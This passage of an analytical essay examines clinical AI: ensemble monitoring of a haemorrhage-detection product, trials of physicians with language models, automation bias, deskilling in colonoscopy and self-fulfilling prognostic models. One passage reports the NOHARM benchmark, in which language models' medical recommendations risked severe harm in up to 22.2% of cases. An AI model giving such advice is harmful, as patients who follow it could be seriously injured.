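A hospital can use a control chart to spot problems with a system, but a radiologist wants a warning about a particular image. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford method meant to provide one. The researchers trained five networks to detect brain haemorrhages on CT scans, the same task as an FDA-cleared commercial product. All five analyse each scan alongside the product, and the number that agree with it is a measure of confidence in its answer. The method needs only the scan and the product's answer.

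The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but in 138 of the product's 592 errors (23%), all five networks made the same mistake. In 117 of those 138 cases, the product had missed a haemorrhage, so a doctor would have seen all six systems agree that there was no bleeding. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* says the monitor failed to detect an error in only 4% of cases, but that is a share of all scans, including those the product read correctly.

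The counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages in the sample, about 40%. A review of 51 studies, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, gives an average sensitivity of 94.5% for such systems, which means missing about 5.5% of haemorrhages, with almost no difference between private and public collections of scans. The Stanford sample contained an unusually large share of haemorrhages and may have been harder than usual, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a hospital that expected 94.5% from this product would have greatly underestimated how many haemorrhages it would miss.

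Fang and colleagues then calculated what effect it would have if a radiologist rechecked every scan that triggered a warning. The monitor gave a warning about a "haemorrhage" answer if no more than two of the five networks agreed with it, and about a "no haemorrhage" answer only if none did. In the table, the gain is the relative improvement in accuracy for each kind of answer, and a false alarm is a warning about a correct answer.

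| Share of patients with a haemorrhage | "Haemorrhage": gain | False alarms | "No haemorrhage": gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% looks large because the product did poorly to begin with. When 5% of patients have a haemorrhage, about 46% of its "haemorrhage" answers are right, and the monitor would raise that to 63%. About 98% of its "no haemorrhage" answers in the same patients were already right, so the gain there was small and most warnings would waste the radiologist's time. All these figures assume that a radiologist who looks again always gets the answer right.

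Cancer is even rarer in breast screening, so a monitor of this kind would probably do little for women the AI clears. It might help more when the AI flags a woman and the radiologist would dismiss the flag. If five other networks also found nothing, the radiologist would have better grounds for doubting the flag than having looked twice herself.

But the monitor will miss errors that all the networks share. If five networks had learned from Zech's pooled X-rays, all five could have picked up the same shortcut and agreed with one another. Fang and colleagues don't know whether the commercial product had learned from the same public scans as their own networks. Systems from different makers can share errors too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different families of language models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

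Distribution shift can also affect the monitor itself. About 41% of its networks' training scans showed a haemorrhage, and the largest networks seem to have fitted that share too closely to perform at their best when only 5% of patients had one. In a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), Fang, Cheuy and colleagues also report that the monitor worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups. It could therefore be unreliable for patients from a group that the product also handles badly.

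### Comparing the image with the training data

Paragon Health Institute proposes that software compare each patient's image with those the maker used to train and test the AI, before the AI reads it. If the image was very unlike them, the doctor could decide not to use the AI, ask for another test, or give the AI's answer less weight. The maker would run the comparison or hand it to a contractor, so it wouldn't have to publish its data.

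The proposal builds on Vandersluis and Savulescu's argument for "selective deployment", using a system only for the groups in which it works well. For example, they argue that hospitals should not use a breast cancer algorithm on men if its makers had data only from women. Paragon objects that such groups are too broad. A woman's scan can be very unusual even if the training data include thousands of women her age, and a man's scan may look quite ordinary.

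Nobody has tested the proposed check yet, and Paragon says that an unusual image doesn't mean the AI will fail. The check would probably be good at noticing a new scanner or a badly positioned patient. But it would measure general features such as contrast and shape, because the maker doesn't disclose which features the AI uses. It could therefore warn about differences that the AI ignores and miss a small one that changes the AI's answer.

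It would also give no warning when the image is familiar but the AI has learned the wrong thing from images like it. A Mount Sinai X-ray and an X-ray with a chest drain each look like thousands of others in Zech's training data. The most dangerous haemorrhages in the Stanford study were faint, and a scan with a very faint one looks much like a normal scan.

### What would understanding add?

The radiologist can ask whether anything has changed since the AI earned its record, such as the software version, the mammography machine or the kind of women who come for screening. She can also ask whether this woman has something unusual, such as an implant or a scar. If either answer is yes, she has a reason to rely on the record less, though she can't tell whether the AI now flags cancer too often or too rarely. If both answers are no, the fact that she sees nothing suspicious on the mammogram doesn't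 show that the record has stopped applying.

She would know more if she understood what the AI relied on. None of the three methods would have been likely to catch the asthma problem before it harmed someone. Until then, a chart of the network's predictions would have looked fine. Other networks trained on the same records would probably have made similar predictions, and asthmatic patients would not have stood out as unusual, because the records included them. But a doctor who could see how the network weighted asthma could have identified the patients in danger beforehand.

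That kind of forecast doesn't require full understanding. Zech and colleagues could not follow their network's calculations, but they suspected it was using the hospital as a clue. They correctly predicted that its score would rise misleadingly if pneumonia was much more common at one hospital. If researchers found that the radiologist's AI relied on fine detail around the edge of a tumour, her clinic could expect trouble from a new machine that smooths its images, and could test the AI on that machine before it missed any cancers. The clinic would still have to count the AI's errors to find out how many cancers it would miss.

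## Do patients fare better when clinicians follow the AI?

Most studies that compare clinicians with AI don't affect anyone's care. Researchers give both the same written case or image, and experts score the answers. These studies can show who gives better answers. Far fewer have tested whether patients end up healthier, which requires treating some patients with the AI's help and others without it, then comparing the results.

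### Clinicians, AI and the two together

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 physicians on five written cases based on real patients. All of them could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The questions were mostly about which tests and treatments to choose. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

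After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, with a margin of error from 2.7 to 10.2. Some of that gain may come from longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders gave points for good answers but deducted none for bad ones, which favours anyone who lists many options. In a separate check for harm, the two groups seemed similar. Graders rated 4.2% of answers with GPT-4 as highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of those without it, but the group without GPT-4 had a larger share of answers with a medium likelihood of harm.

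The experts' scores are also a weaker standard for management than for diagnosis, because management often has no single right answer. Goh and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre spot on the lung, for which the best choice might be an immediate biopsy if the patient is unlikely to come back, or repeated scans if the patient has a short life expectancy.

Diagnosis has a clearer right answer. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 physicians 302 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. Two physicians read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists. They could use search engines and reference works, and one of them could also use AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnosis.

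The physicians' lists included the correct diagnosis in about a third of cases before any help, in 44.4% after searching, and in 51.7% with AMIE. AMIE's lists included it in 59.1%, even though AMIE had only the text and the physicians also saw images and tables.

AMIE mainly helped the physicians think of more possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right about as often with AMIE (25.2% of cases) as with search (24.3%). AMIE doesn't seem to have misled them often, since the correct diagnosis dropped off the list in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search.

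In an earlier trial, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six diagnostic cases. Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to them, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. Here are the three studies together:

| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (Goh and colleagues, 2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
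| Management, 5 cases (Goh and colleagues, 2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult diagnoses, 302 cases (McDuff and colleagues) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

On these cases, a physician who copied the AI's answers would have scored at least as well as one who consulted it and then decided for herself. In the management trial, the AI's lead over physicians working without it could be due to chance. In the diagnostic trial, it led them by 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

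### Why radiologists gain so little from a good AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did look for an explanation in a larger experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They then estimated how likely each abnormality was and said whether they would treat it or follow it up.

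The AI, which saw only the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history made them slightly more accurate.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when it gave an intermediate probability, and when the radiologist had already been confident, usually correctly, that the abnormality was absent.

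To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula for how people combine evidence:

log odds with AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's answer) + d × log(her own odds)

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists' d was 0.88, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. The same error can change the decision of the invented clinician from earlier. The AI's "disease" result has a likelihood ratio of 19 and her own evidence is 4 to 1 against disease, so the correct chance of disease is 83%. If her d is 1 but her b is only 0.4, she arrives at 45% and keeps her own answer.

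Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the losses, however. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. She gains less than she could, yet whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is better.

The losses come from a second mistake: the radiologists treated the AI's answer as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and correctly decides that it is harmless. The AI reports a 40% chance of disease because of the same shadow. She then raises her estimate as though the AI had found something new.

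Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most patients should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI. This supports systems such as CoDoC, which divide patients between the AI and the clinician. It also suggests that telling radiologists to "take the AI into account" is poor advice unless someone teaches them how.

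Before they started, the radiologists learned how the AI had performed and saw 50 of its answers. That may be too little for them to learn when the AI's opinion adds something to their own, and they weren't told case by case who had been right. Results also varied widely between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it.

The experiment measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, not by biopsy or follow-up. These five had the patients' clinical histories and the AI did not, which probably put the AI at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence about how radiologists use advice, but weaker evidence about the quality of the advice.

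### Seventy-six emergency patients

The language models in the table are old, and a newer one did much better on some of the same cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps, on the five management cases from Goh's trial (*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*). Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for physicians using GPT-4. No physicians used o1-preview on those cases, so we don't know how well they would have scored with it. On the six diagnostic cases, o1-preview scored 97%, but its small lead over GPT-4's 92% could easily be due to chance.

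The study, which appeared in *Science*, also used records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit. Two other physicians rated the lists without being told who had written them, and nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

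| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's advantage was clearest when patients arrived, which was when there was least information. It was right about nine more patients than the better of the two physicians. By the time patients were admitted, its lead was two patients, which could easily be chance.

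The study used real records, with the gaps and clutter that written test cases leave out, so it is better evidence than another set of test cases would be. But the AI and the two physicians worked only from text. Unlike the emergency staff who treated these patients, they could not see how ill the patients looked or hear how they described their pain.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often have more urgent things to decide than the exact diagnosis, such as who needs treatment first and who can go home. Because the last stage was admission, the sample seems to consist of patients ill enough to stay. The sample therefore can't show how many healthy people an AI would have kept in hospital unnecessarily. In another experiment, with virtual patients, o1-preview listed most of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss, but not significantly more than physicians did.

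OpenAI had already replaced o1 by the time the study appeared. Newer models may well do better, but hospitals would have to test them to find out. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, said the results hold for real clinical data but don't show that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care" (Narang, 2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*). He sees the AI as a second check that could warn doctors who are heading in the wrong direction.

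*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of this kind in its supplement, including the ones by Goh, McDuff and Brodeur. The AI did better than the physicians in all eight. In three of the others, the "patients" were actors who typed their answers in a chat window, a format the physicians weren't used to. The comment concludes that the results don't establish that AI is safe or effective in real care.

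### When the advice is wrong

A clinician who follows the AI more often will also follow it more often when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six fictitious cases and let them consult ChatGPT's suggestions. One group's suggestions were error-free, while the researchers had deliberately added serious errors to the other group's. About 70% of the physicians in both groups looked at the suggestions. The group with the errors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

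All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and such training included ways to evaluate an AI's output, according to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*. That makes the result more worrying. But the 14-point gap is between physicians who received good advice and physicians who received bad advice. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the other group.

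Qazi and colleagues interpret the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it as one otherwise would. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that label in a reply. They propose that how clinicians and AI work together should depend on which of them performs better at the task.

The label can mislead when a trial includes only patients the AI gets wrong. In the invented example from earlier, the AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and the clinician would have been right about 40 of those. If she always followed the AI, a trial of just those 50 patients would show her accuracy falling from 80% to zero, and she would seem badly biased. Yet across all 1,000 patients she would make 50 mistakes, instead of the 200 she would make on her own.

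A lower score after bad advice doesn't by itself show that a clinician was careless. Researchers would also need to know whether she skipped a check she would otherwise have made, or gave the AI more weight than its record deserved. *Trust or Verify?* treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, without separating carelessness from reasonable reliance on advice that turned out to be wrong.

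This defence applies only to physicians who had reason to think the AI was usually right. A radiologist who has watched a system for years may have such a reason. The physicians in Qazi's study used a general chatbot on written cases, and they could compare its suggestions with the facts of each case. Some probably accepted its answers too easily.

The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI too little weight, and some of the physicians in Qazi's seem to have given it too much. These findings are compatible because the studies involved different tasks, professions and kinds of AI output. A chatbot gives a fluent argument, whereas the radiology system gave only a probability, and experiments on explanations have found that a written argument can make people follow wrong answers more often. A hospital can't assume, without checking, that its own staff will give an AI too little weight or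 too much.

The harm from bad advice also depends on how often it occurs, which Qazi's trial can't show because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a benchmark in which researchers tested 31 language models on 100 real cases where primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Recommendations had the potential to cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's score on the usual medical tests only moderately predicted how safe its advice was.

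Zwaan and her colleagues suggest matching the form of collaboration to performance, which is a sensible response to both kinds of mistake. Asking a clinician to check every answer may do more harm than good if the AI is clearly better at the task. If the clinician is better, the AI's role might be limited to prompting her to look again. But a hospital has to know which of them is better at which kind of case, and that requires a count of how their past disagreements were settled, which hospitals rarely have.

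### What happened to the women in Sweden

The best evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two readers. In the AI-supported group, the AI's risk score determined how many readers examined each scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
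| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers are the most important result here because screening failed to catch them in time. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI arm would not have noticeably more of them, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI arm also did about 44% fewer readings, so the service achieved at least comparable results with much less of their time.

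Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, yet that arm had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial assigned women to the two arms at random, so about as many should have had cancer in each. Most of the additional cancers must therefore be ones that would have shown up at a later screening, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour two years earlier may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have harmed her leads to treatment she didn't need. The trial has not followed the women long enough to show how many of the 76 were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

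MASAI also doesn't show that radiologists should defer to the AI. Radiologists in the trial made every decision to recall a woman, and they could dismiss the AI's marks. The benefit might have come from the marks, from a second reader's attention to the women at highest risk, or from both. The radiologist with this morning's mammogram can conclude that a service does well when an AI directs its readers' attention, but not that she should recall a woman after looking where the AI pointed and seeing nothing.

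Elsewhere the results are mixed. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* mentions a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model advised clinicians during visits. The clinicians' notes on diagnosis and treatment improved, but treatment failed about as often as before. The advice may have improved the notes more than the care, or many patients may have had illnesses that would have got better whether or not their clinician had the advice.

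An AI did better in a narrower job, adjusting insulin doses. In a 2023 trial with type 2 diabetes patients, people who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. The AI could do this without reasoning better than a physician, because a program can contact patients every day and a physician usually can't. Reaching the best dose sooner is a benefit, but it doesn't show that patients had fewer complications.

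### Would the AI do better by itself?

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their argument. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who corrects its work will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" areas of care by 2030.

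Two of the authors would profit if the argument is right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health, OpenAI and other AI ventures. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

Their main evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. The proposed explanations are people's reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice and the loss of skill that may come from relying on AI.

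This fits Goh's diagnostic trial and McDuff's study, in which physicians did worse than an AI they could consult, though in Goh's management trial physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The essay's averages also describe only how people have used AI so far. In Agarwal's experiment, an ideal combination of the radiologist's assessment and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they lost the benefit by combining the two assessments badly. So the essay may be right about what usually happens today, but human input doesn't have to make the results worse.

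Some of the essay's other comparisons are less impressive than they look. Medical Economics reports that the essay contrasts OpenAI's o3, which put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, with 20 physicians who did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. That 15.9% matches the score of McDuff and colleagues' physicians before they were allowed to look anything up. With a search engine, the same physicians got 24.3%, and o3 would still be well ahead of them. In another comparison, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access. A fair comparison would give doctors the resources they use every day.

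The authors also compare medicine with chess, where computers eventually did better alone than with human partners. A chess program has the full position, and the rules determine who has won. A medical AI often lacks some information about the patient, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result.

They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated patients, and that physicians matched or outperformed AI in a few recent studies. In September, Emanuel and Baker-Butler made a more limited claim in the title of an opinion piece, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*. That claim is much easier to believe than one about medical care as a whole. A system for diabetic eye disease already works without a doctor checking its answers.

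Ranji objects that the essay mistakes better process for better care. Hospitals spent decades improving things that were easy to measure, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, and found that patients didn't always benefit. Most of the studies in the essay measure similar things, such as whether the AI asked the right questions or named the right disease. He asks for comparisons in real clinics that also measure patients' experiences and unintended harm.

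His objection is strong against the claim that AI alone would give patients better care. It is weaker as a defence of present practice, because there is equally little outcome evidence that patients benefit when a physician checks a better AI. A correct diagnosis is also more than a matter of process for a woman with an early cancer, since she can't get the right treatment without it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and has a stake in the question, insists that physicians must stay involved. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who asks whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them. He also says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

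Many patients would probably share his preference, but that doesn't show who would treat the chest pain more successfully. In his second point, he perhaps concedes more than he intends. If diagnosis is only one part of medicine, an AI could be better at it even if a physician is still needed for the rest. Diagnosis, the part he sets aside, takes up most of the day for a radiologist who reads screening mammograms.

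A trial could settle much of this for a particular task by assigning some patients to a clinician, some to a clinician with AI and some to AI alone, and comparing their outcomes. MASAI had no group whose mammograms only the AI read, so it can't show whether the Swedish radiologists improved on the AI's answers or made them worse. Emanuel and his co-authors note that current rules on liability, regulation and payment make it hard to test AI alone in real clinics.

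## Does deferring destroy the means of checking?

A medical AI's record was useful because it compared the AI's answers with those of clinicians who had reached their own conclusions. If a hospital lets clinicians follow the AI because of that record, and they start adopting its answers, they may become worse at diagnosis, and their diagnoses in later cases no longer provide an independent check on the AI.

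### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's skill through reliance on a tool. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

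*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. It compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after. In the second period the software was switched on only on some days, so the same 19 doctors still did many examinations without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

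| | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the AI had raised detection by about 3 points. But detection with the AI on was still lower than in the first row, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had declined.

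The fall has other possible explanations. No centre went without AI for comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most, as one would expect if their early results had been partly luck. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall, but the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

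Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully because they had become used to the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues propose something similar, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

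A later Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
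| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Detection may therefore fall while doctors expect help and recover once they no longer have it.

But the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Their results are also compatible with a lasting fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors gained roughly 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

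Two other studies offer some evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady over three years. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown that it lasts.

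### When nobody checks a "clear"

Deference can make the AI's track record less reliable even if clinicians keep all their skill. If the radiologist follows a flag, follow-up tests show whether it was right, but if she follows a "clear", nobody looks further. Deferring to the AI about this morning's mammogram would therefore lead to a check of its answer, but deferring about the other women would remove a check on its answers.

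Suppose a screening service examines 50,000 women, of whom 250 have cancer. The AI flags 200 of the 250. The radiologists, reading without the AI, would find 140 of those 200 and another 40 that the AI misses. The next table compares three policies, assuming that half of the cancers missed at screening cause symptoms within two years.

| | Either can recall | Radiologists follow the AI | Radiologists follow an AI that has got worse |
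|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Cancers found at screening | 240 | 200 | 150 |
| AI's sensitivity, judged at screening | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Cancers found in the next two years | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| AI's sensitivity, judged after two years | 82% | 89% | 75% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 60% |

When the radiologists begin to follow the AI, its score at screening rises from 83% to 100%. The AI has not changed, and 40 women now go home with cancers that a radiologist would have found. The score stays at 100% even when the AI gets worse. A control chart might show that the service was finding fewer cancers, but the managers could wrongly conclude that the women being screened were healthier. Follow-up makes the score more accurate, but it is still too high.

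*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports that if the AI cleared the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores, it would clear only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening but 34.5% of those found between screenings. It would clear 9.4% of both kinds combined, about five times the rate for cancers found at screening alone.

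The true diagnosis is often unavailable, so some monitoring methods measure how often clinicians agree with the AI. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, includes such a measure. Agreement rates can reveal a problem while radiologists reach their own diagnoses, but once they defer, agreement will rise whether or not the AI is accurate. If the maker then retrains the AI on their diagnoses, it will partly be learning from its own earlier answers.

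### Predictions that make themselves true

An AI that wrongly clears a patient of cancer can delay the diagnosis, but the cancer is still there to be found. A prognosis, by contrast, can change the patient's outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that such a prediction can harm patients and still look accurate.

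In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with an end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

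Here is the example with invented numbers:

| | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC goes up. The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours below the others, and the gap between the two groups is now wider.

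A calibration check would show a change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. The hospital might decide that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 20%, and would be right for as long as the hospital withheld treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cycle for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. In its example, a model gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patients denied ECMO die, and the retrained model gives the next such patients a 0% chance.

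A helpful model can also come to look inaccurate. If a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off even though it was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed any treatment in a way that affected the outcome. Their proof covers a simple case, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. The general warning against judging a model in use by its accuracy doesn't depend on those details, but their rules for telling harm from benefit by a change in AUC may.

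Doctors faced this problem before they had AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. The patients die, and the doctors can't find out whether they would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that there is a problem even when a patient would have died anyway. The prediction was then correct, but the doctors still couldn't learn that it was.

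### What would it cost to keep checking?

The simplest remedy is for the radiologist to record her own reading before the AI's answer appears. The service can then still count disagreements, even if she always follows the AI. But she has to read every image in full, so the service loses much of the time the AI could save. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected AI support. Her first reading may therefore be worse than one she would make with no AI at all.

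Another remedy is to have radiologists read a random share of mammograms with no AI. To notice a fall from one rate, p₁, to another, p₂, the service needs about this many cases both before and after:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the earlier calculation about disagreements.

| What might fall | From | To | Cases needed before and after |
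|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists' detection rate without AI | 28% | 22% | 810 colonoscopies |
| | 28% | 25% | 3,400 colonoscopies |
| Radiologists' sensitivity without AI | 72% | 62% | 340 cancers |
| | 72% | 67% | 1,330 cancers |
| AI's sensitivity | 80% | 70% | 290 cancers |
| | 80% | 60% | 80 cancers |

Pedersen and colleagues calculated that their Norwegian trial needed 688 colonoscopies per phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%. This formula gives about 1,370, which would make the trial too small.

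A national service that screens 600,000 women a year could have radiologists read 5% of the mammograms without the AI's help. Those 30,000 mammograms would include about 150 cancers, so it would take a little over two years to collect the 340 needed to notice a ten-point fall in the radiologists' sensitivity. The service could also run the AI afterwards on the cancers the radiologists found, about 108 a year, and count how many it flagged. Nine months would be enough to notice a large fall in the AI's sensitivity, to 60%. This check would overstate the AI's sensitivity if the AI and the radiologists tended to miss the same cancers, but the cancers counted would not depend on what the AI had flagged.

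Each radiologist would read about 250 mammograms blind each year, with one cancer among them. That is too few cancers to show whether she is getting worse, though the service can use the blind sample to measure how its radiologists are doing as a group.

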